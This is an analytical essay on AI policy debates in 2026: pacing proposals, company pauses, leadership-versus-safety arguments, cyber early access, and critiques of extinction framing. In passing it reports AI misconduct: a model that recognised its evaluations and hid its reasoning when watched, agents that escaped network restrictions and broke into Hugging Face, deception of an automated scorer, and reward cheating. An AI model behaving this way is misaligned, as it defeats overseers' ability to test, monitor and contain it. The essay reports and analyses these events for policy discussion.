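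Anthropic had recently been pitching a weaker proposal to Congress. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, describes a draft bill that leaked in October. It would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei has not named a bill or a sponsor for the waiting period.

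### The waiting period

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of work. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters training data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. He thinks AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it do so.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. The company could not use that model to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. People would have that time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei thinks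 even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated how much time the 14-day wait could gain. He assumed that once self-improvement took off, Anthropic would build six more generations of its Claude models before it could no longer stop them. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total, 60-day waits 360 days, and 90-day waits 540 days.

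These totals are upper limits because they assume that no progress happens during a wait. The rule would forbid only one use of one model. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, and engineers could prepare the data and chips for the next training run. If work continued at a fraction *s* of the speed it would have with the new model, the true delay would be the wait multiplied by (1 − *s*), so a 14-day wait at half speed would delay progress by seven days.

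| Length of each wait | Most it can add over six generations | Added if work continues at half speed | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 84 days | 42 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 4 |

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Over six generations, 60-day waits would add at most 360 days, even if all other work stopped during them. Waits of 90 days would add a year only if work during them slowed to less than a third of its usual speed.

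The last column supports a better argument for the rule. It assumes that each model needs help from the one before and takes no time to build. If a new generation takes six months, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third. If AI cut the work to ten days, the same wait would make the cycle seven times as long. The rule would therefore have the most effect in the situation Amodei fears. It would have much less effect if a company could make many small improvements, none large enough to count as "significantly greater capabilities".

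### OpenAI's limit on capability

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A waiting period between models, by contrast, slows development but sets no end point. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

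The proposal's second principle is that developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

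OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and lower scores are better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token.

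Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal standard. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains models make from step-by-step reasoning. The scores published so far come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity is also not a useful way to compare models with people, because even fairly small language models already predict text better than people do. OpenAI would need other tests to judge how far a model exceeded human ability.

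Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman do not give a figure for any threshold or say who would enforce it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier capability and creating an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects.

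### What the companies have done

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after alarming discoveries about its systems. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, Axios reported. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, praises this as an expensive decision but reports that GPT-6 Astra later recognized about half of its safety tests as tests. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers informed OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, Rodriguez says, and the company released it anyway.

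OpenAI's September pause was wider, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. It began within days of 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost", which it cites as a reason for common standards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is right, this is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product launch over a danger it found in its own testing.

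Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It says it acted before anything went wrong. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. He accepts that smaller experiments, which have continued, will offset part of the delay.

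Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it can detect misuse better. The pause came late, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By its own account, the company gave up more earlier in the year, when it withheld Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

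But Anthropic has weakened its own written safety commitments. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had reported an earlier retreat in May 2025. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, including the warning signs that would trigger them, before it reached the third, but it released a model at the third level without detailing those warning signs. A spokesperson said that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy.

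Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have similarly allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards. Both companies have given up time and revenue in particular cases but kept the right to continue if competitors do. This supports Amodei's argument for a law and is a reason not to rely on promises such as the 14-day wait.

### Whether it is enough

Häggström thinks Amodei should stop. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if competitors don't.

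Amodei answers that a leading company can push its competitors towards safer practices. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, its competitors become interested in that policy. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile, since a company in second place can also set an example. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is an argument against stopping alone, and that argument would be much weaker if those states stopped too.

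The 84 days are a fair measure of Anthropic's own experiment but not of the law Amodei wants. His fifth principle has no time limit, so a regulator could hold a model back for as long as its safeguards fell short. That could take weeks or years, depending on the thresholds, which he leaves to an agency. Until someone proposes figures for them, neither Häggström nor Amodei can show how much the full plan would slow development.

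### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay had happened. The public never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts. The claim has some independent support, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, but the prospectus gives investors no way to check the dates.

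Outsiders can see when a company releases a model to the public, and they can read METR's published findings. But they cannot see which tasks a new model performs inside the company during its first 14 days, or tell whether staff apply the exemption for safety research honestly. Even an honest company would find some work hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more accurately makes it safer but also makes it a better research assistant.

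Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem. A company could give them its training schedule in advance and a log of every task that used the new model. The evaluators could then publish whether the company had followed the rule, without revealing its trade secrets. Amodei suggests that evaluators could judge what counts as safety research, but he does not say that anyone is checking the current experiment.

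### Who would gain from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the leaders write the rules and keep others out. His criticism appears in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on Freedom Bunker, a partisan website hostile to Amodei's plan. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a challenger with far less money would have to pay for the same tests, evaluators and delays as Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion. Critics also find the timing convenient, since Anthropic published the second essay eleven days after its shares began trading.

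Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period might even help challengers. A 90-day wait could use up most of a leader's advantage, while a company building a model no better than its competitors' might not have to wait at all if the law compares new models with the best in the industry. A fixed standard would be safer, because a second dangerous model is as dangerous as the first, but it would put the same burden on companies trying to catch up.

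### Who would enforce them

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Those officials would need unusual skill to judge whether a company's safeguards match its model, and the companies can pay specialists far more than a government can. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and make sure the evaluators have funding and access. Licensed testers would also spread the work beyond a single agency. But if companies chose and paid their own testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient.

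Even regulators with access and expertise may act too slowly. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Keeping the regulator independent would also be difficult, as the disputed June ban on Mythos showed. An official with the power to extend a waiting period "substantially" could use that power to punish one company or protect another. Requiring a judge's approval, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, would make such abuse harder. But the draft also required officials to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage, which might be hard to do for a model still in training.

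## The case for keeping the lead and managing security threats

Trump's officials oppose pacing partly because they fear that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI first. Dario Amodei shares that fear but would slow down anyway. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, sees the country's lead as its main protection and does not want to give any of it up. Another group, mostly former officials and researchers at security think tanks, accepts that the dangers are serious but wants the government to learn to measure and manage them before it limits development.

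### The argument from leadership

When Clayton took the job, he said the risk of not being first was high because falling behind "increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries". Being first would help the country deal with those risks, he said, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he names Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as China, as capable rivals.

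The best evidence for his view is Claude Mythos Preview. Because an American company built it first, American defenders were among the first to use it. A hostile government with the same model could have kept secret the flaws it found and used them in attacks. Rules on American companies would not have prevented that.

The administration also argues that too much regulation would hold AI back. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, quotes JD Vance's warning in Paris that excessive restriction would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". It also quotes Trump, who said at the launch of his AI Action Plan, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart." Clayton thinks existing laws on consumer protection and product liability can deal with harm from AI. According to Asianet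 Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he told CNBC that the government would treat AI as it had treated aviation, when it "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

Together these statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Other countries will keep building more powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. The best system is more dangerous in the hands of a hostile government than in those of an American company.
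3. A country that is ahead can find weaknesses and repair them before its rivals attack.
4. New binding rules would cost more in speed than they gained in safety, and would shield the largest companies from competition.
5. The country in front can control what it builds.

Officials defend the first four in public but rarely mention the fifth, though they have not ignored it entirely. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting, in October, Clayton's group asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". David Sacks leads the council.

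### Rules, aviation and Sacks's challenge

Clayton's comparison with aviation weakens his argument. An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until a federal agency has certified its design. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, also relies on compulsory disclosure. Product liability law mostly applies after someone has suffered harm, which is late if the harm is a catastrophe. In his defence, Congress first regulated civil aviation in 1926, more than twenty years after the Wright brothers flew, so its rules could draw on experience. Regulators have much less experience of frontier AI, but they may not be able to wait as long.

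Townhall makes the argument about large companies more bluntly than Vance did. It treats the AI companies' requests for regulation as a likely case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. That is a fair worry, but it also applies to the voluntary approach, because under the White House Accord six of the largest technology companies work out the standards for their own audits.

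Sacks says that if the companies are worried about models they have not released, they can slow down without anyone's permission. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that his company had slowed down "multiple times" but that one company's restraint could not solve a "collective action problem". NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) notes that Clark did not say what Anthropic had slowed, or for how long.

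Sacks is right that companies can delay work despite competition, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so this year. But his advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's reasoning. Clayton says the United States must not hold back, because its rivals would carry on, and the companies say the same about one another.

### Whether being first reduces loss of control

A lead in AI helps against misuse by foreign governments, but it is much less clear that it helps against loss of control, because that danger comes from the leader's own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to one of the world's leading AI companies. A leader also encounters each new AI capability first, so it cannot learn from others' mistakes.

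The lead could still help indirectly, by providing more time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China for this reason, and to gain leverage in negotiations. But ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former adviser to Joe Biden, says that leadership in computing power provides "time, not safety". The extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to test and fix their models, which can mean holding a model back. Clayton has ruled out a pause and has not said when the country would give up any of its lead to be more cautious.

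Fist and colleagues want officials to decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes too risky. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes automation safer. They are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, because governments might carry it out badly.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, casts the most doubt on the fifth premise. In lectures in November, he argued that developers cannot yet rely on any available fix for models that cheat and lie to get high scores (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the first country to reach a dangerous ability is also the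 first exposed to it.

People who put leadership first reasonably reply that American restraint would not make a Chinese system any safer, and an AI that escaped its developers in China could attack American computers too. They argue it would therefore be better for the more careful country to lead. "We have to lead and lead responsibly," Clayton said in October. This argument depends on American developers being more careful, and OpenAI's handling of its tests in the summer is poor evidence that they are.

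Racing ahead could also provoke an attack. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors argued that a country close to building superintelligence should expect sabotage from its rivals, because they would not accept permanent inferiority. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports doubts from experts at the research organisation RAND, who said that cloud computing leaves no single site to disable and that governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had got.

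Governments may try sabotage despite those doubts about whether it would work. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the United States develop ways to "track, assess, and potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects. If a think tank close to Trump recommends this, planners in Beijing have probably considered it too.

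### Building state capacity first

Dean Ball advised Trump's White House on emerging technology in 2025, and Buchanan was a special adviser on AI under Biden. In May 2026 they published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* in The New York Times (Ball, 2026). They warned that AI already "poses immediate risks to national security" and would overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government unless it changed course. They wanted a plan that both parties could support, and they did not propose dropping out of the competition with authoritarian powers. About six weeks later Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI (Page, 2026), so he now has a personal interest in what the government does.

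The June ban shows why governments might need to build capacity before they impose limits. Page reports that the ban followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose staff had found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the more restricted version of Mythos 5. The Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The models stayed offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" because officials and companies had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went. Officials with their own tests and a settled procedure might have found a narrower remedy.

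Egan and colleagues add a political reason to prepare, arguing that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades. On this view, managing the risks protects the American lead, so Trump's officials have a reason to do it even if they care only about winning.

Rosen and Covino wrote the most detailed plan, *After Mythos*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Hersman, who once directed the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes a new AI Threat Fusion Center.

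| Proposal | Testing models | Reports and intelligence | Protecting model weights | Helping defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues (CNAS, November 2025) | Fund CAISI properly and make it the lead agency on AI risk | Protect whistleblowers and review incidents afterwards | No separate recommendation | Practise responses with AI companies |
| Rosen and Covino (IAPS, 2026) | Have CAISI test internal models and look for loss of control | Have the director of national intelligence's office combine secret intelligence with CAISI's findings | Set standards for secure data centres, and have the NSA help companies detect intruders | Use AI to test federal networks for weaknesses and to disrupt hostile agents |
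| Hersman (July 2026) | Run classified tests | Exchange classified threat information with companies in both directions | Collect evidence of foreign targeting | Send warnings in a crisis |

Of the three plans, Rosen and Covino's comes closest to addressing what went wrong at OpenAI, though they wrote it before the attack on Hugging Face. They noticed that CAISI's agreements with developers appeared to cover only models meant for release. Companies often use their strongest models internally first, so CAISI could miss the most dangerous ones. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on such internal models. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year.

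Hersman starts with biological weapons because companies and intelligence agencies each have information the other lacks. A company can see that a user keeps asking suspicious questions about a virus, while an agency may know which groups are trying to make one. A company that shares a weapons-related finding now could break export-control law, so staying silent is often safer. Her proposed center would offer legal protection and bar officials from using what companies share to punish them.

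That protection could also shelter a careless company. American aviation offers a possible compromise. Pilots who report their own mistakes in confidence can avoid some penalties, but accidents are not covered. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to report near misses and still let regulators pursue a case like the Hugging Face attack. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies over such incidents, according to Townhall.

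These plans rely mainly on voluntary cooperation, and people who want to slow development object that an agency that can measure a danger may still be unable to stop it. Egan and colleagues partly agree. They expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies lose more by being open, and they want officials to draft compulsory rules now in case they need them.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries about the opposite, that a stronger security state will keep the technology for itself. He accepts that the dangers are real and that governments will step in, but wants measures that spread some of the power. He reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models, so outsiders cannot judge whom it favours.

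### The head start for defenders

The argument for early access depends on who gains more from AI models that can find software flaws. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can use AI to fix code before they ship it. One repair can also protect everyone who installs it. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and Anthropic thinks attackers could have the advantage in the short run if companies release such models carelessly.

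Early access works if defenders can find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get people to install it before attackers have a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April test result by May, so the head start was short. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends keeping export controls on chips, since computing power helps attackers train models and get better results from them.

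Early results were good where companies could fix their own code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws of every severity, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures.

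| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported six to seven flaws for every one that maintainers fixed. Some of the backlog consists of false reports, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check. The count of fixes also leaves out any that Anthropic does not know about. But a patch protects only the people who install it.

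Critics give a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repair. He also notes that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

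Maintainers disagree about the quality of the reports. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, according to VulnCheck. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes encryption software, found Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

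It is harder to measure whether defenders have outpaced attackers. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But attackers may have exploited so few because defenders repaired the flaws in time. It would help to know how often attackers exploit comparable flaws that people found without AI.

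The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency recorded this autumn exploited flaws that defenders already knew about, which suggests a different weakness in the case for early access. Finding more flaws does not help an organisation that has not installed last year's patches. Supporters of early access can fairly answer that this calls for more help with repairs, and that attackers might have found the same flaws first if defenders had no head start. Rosen and Covino argue that early access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information quickly enough for people to patch.

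More secure software would also make loss of control less dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a software flaw, and an agent that attacks without being told to needs such flaws as much as a criminal does. Fixing them limits how far the agent can get, but does not make it less likely to attack.

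## The case that extinction is the wrong worry

Some critics doubt that governments should be debating human extinction at all. They accept that AI agents have broken into companies, and most of them want something done about it, but they prefer ordinary tools such as security standards and lawsuits to bans or waiting periods. People often run four of their arguments together:

- AI is a normal technology, whose effects will arrive slowly because institutions adopt new things slowly.
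- Nobody has described how today's systems could lead to extinction, so the probabilities people quote have no basis.
- Talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already does, such as surveillance, job losses and fraud.
- Warnings serve the AI companies, because they excite investors and invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

A critic can hold one of these views and reject another. Audrey Watters, for example, criticizes AI in education, but in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) she refuses to call AI normal. A warning can also be true even if it is good for business.

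### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the first argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like "a separate species" that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

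In their account, a new ability changes little until someone builds a product around it, customers learn to trust it and employers reorganise their work. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but their productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had put a motor on each machine and rearranged the floor. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI faces so many such bottlenecks that its effects will take "decades, not months or years". That would give people time to find faults and write rules.

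The argument works best for effects that need many people's cooperation. A hospital can refuse to let an AI system prescribe drugs, and an employer cannot replace its staff until the software does their work reliably. The argument works less well for attacks like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which didn't require anyone at Hugging Face to adopt anything first.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes their earlier claim that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that they paid too little attention to dangers during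 development and testing, and that they trusted companies too readily to take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve at hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor stand by what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will cause small harms before large ones. The July agents fit it, because they were bad at hiding their traces and people discovered them before they had done very serious damage. But OpenAI's handling of the affair exposes a weak point, because its staff had several warnings between May and July and did not understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it an open question whether the companies will now change.

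The journalist Derek Thompson gives a reason to doubt the comparison with earlier inventions. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If AI can design better AI, progress inside a laboratory need not wait for hospitals or employers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August article, "AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research". In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI, points the other way. Still, AI could speed up research a good deal without being able to do it alone.

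### The missing path and the numbers

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, answers "Not really" to the question of whether AI could kill us all. Writing for GZERO Media, he notes that Jacob Coxon, when pressed for details, mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. Bremmer calls these "crisis risks", which could cause panic and even deaths but would not end civilisation. He thinks they justify anxiety and regulation.

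Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who claim no expertise in AI, come to the subject from environmental policy, where they spent years separating real dangers from apocalyptic ones. They want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to set out the steps that lead to it and the assumptions behind any estimate of its likelihood. Their example of how badly this goes is a 2025 RAND study, whose researchers tried to rule out extinction scenarios one at a time. The researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions. But they thought an AI system could plausibly make potent greenhouse gases in secret on a huge scale. The two writers ask why a system that could commandeer so much industry could not also make more warheads.

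That is a fair hit, but the RAND study is more useful than they allow. Its researchers also listed what an AI system would need to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control of important physical systems
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- enough skill at persuasion and deception to get people's help and avoid detection

OpenAI's agents in July showed signs only of the last, and mostly towards an automated scorer. Governments could watch for each of the four.

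Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, finds a gap much earlier in the argument. He says nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible. In his view, the companies avoid this difficulty by assuming their models will work out the missing steps, an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

Stuart Russell, one of the scientists most worried about extinction, replies that people should not expect to foresee how AI would cause it. Chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans might wipe them out, he says in Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. Similarly, a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But that prediction rests on the records of thousands of games, and superintelligent machines have no such record. Russell's reply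 is a good reason not to treat the lack of a known path to extinction as proof of safety, but it does not help anyone judge how likely extinction is. He says that the fear does not concern current systems, and that over the next year or two he expects more danger from people misusing AI.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the same reporters that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor had argued this at length in a July 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". Insurers estimate probabilities by counting similar cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Engineers can calculate probabilities from a tested theory of how parts fail, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check for an event like this. A forecaster who gives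 a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days can be checked by whether it rains on about a hundred of them, but there is no such series of cases for extinction.

If an estimate of 10% has no basis, neither does the near-zero figure that some critics seem to have in mind. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report and two other reviews to show that extinction is "far from an expert consensus". That is correct, but the lack of consensus does not show that experts have ruled extinction out.

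The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing over the numbers concedes too much. He objects to the assumption that the people who build AI know best what it will do, and he accuses the industry of having set the terms of the debate for years. This is partly persuasive, because the extinction scenarios depend on epidemics, nuclear command and how quickly factories can change what they make, and training language models teaches a person little about any of these. But company staff have seen evidence that outsiders have not on the narrower question of whether developers can control their own models.

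### Attention to present harms

The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* reports that some progressives believe AI companies deliberately promote stories of all-powerful machines to distract people from polluting data centres and job losses. But talk of extinction can draw attention away from other harms even if companies don't intend it to. Legislators have few days for hearings, newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited money. Whatever they devote to extinction is unavailable for fraud, discrimination or police surveillance.

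In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

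The large sample and clear result are strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction replaces other fears. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 is consistent with that result, since about as many adults wanted the government to protect the workforce as to keep AI under human control. But people answering a survey can express both worries without having to choose between them. The experiments measured how ordinary people felt just after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics mostly worry that extinction will take up the time of officials, journalists and funders over months or years. Hoes and Gilardi also published before warnings of extinction filled the news for weeks in 2026.

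Institutions' actions give the critics mixed support. The White House Accord has nothing on jobs, discrimination or surveillance, as the critics would expect, but Trump's legislative framework in March left out catastrophic risk instead. In September, at the height of the alarm over Coxon's post, the AI-related bill that House leaders had ready was about data centres. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias in February 2025 because of a shift towards national security, not because of concern about extinction, which ministers were already moving away from.

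Warnings about the distant future haven't stopped companies from reporting present abuses either. Bremmer lists several that Anthropic disclosed within a few weeks, including China's use of its AI to watch the Uyghur minority. To test properly whether extinction warnings distract institutions, researchers could count hearings, investigations, grants and news stories about fraud, surveillance and employment before and after September 2026. A fall after that month in the places where the extinction story was most prominent would be evidence of distraction.

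An article for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, made a milder case in 2025. It welcomed the shift away from existential risk at the Paris summit "for the time being", because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent. But it also argued that policymakers must understand the existential threat as AI systems approach human abilities. In September 2026 scholars from across Brookings returned to the question in *Is the AI existential threat real* and discussed which regulations the risks call for.

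### Whether the warnings are good for business

The AI industry regularly tells people that its technology could kill them because this "excites investors", according to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*. The reasoning is that a machine powerful enough to end the world must also be worth a lot of money. Bremmer adds another motive, which is that a general slowdown would suit AI companies because they are struggling to finance and build their data centres.

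Anthropic's stock-market listing gave it a strong incentive to look powerful. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above its initial price range, and they began trading on 19 November. Including a private placement, it raised more than $107 billion in the largest listing in history, and the shares closed that day up 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the stakes of Dario Amodei and his six co-founders were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

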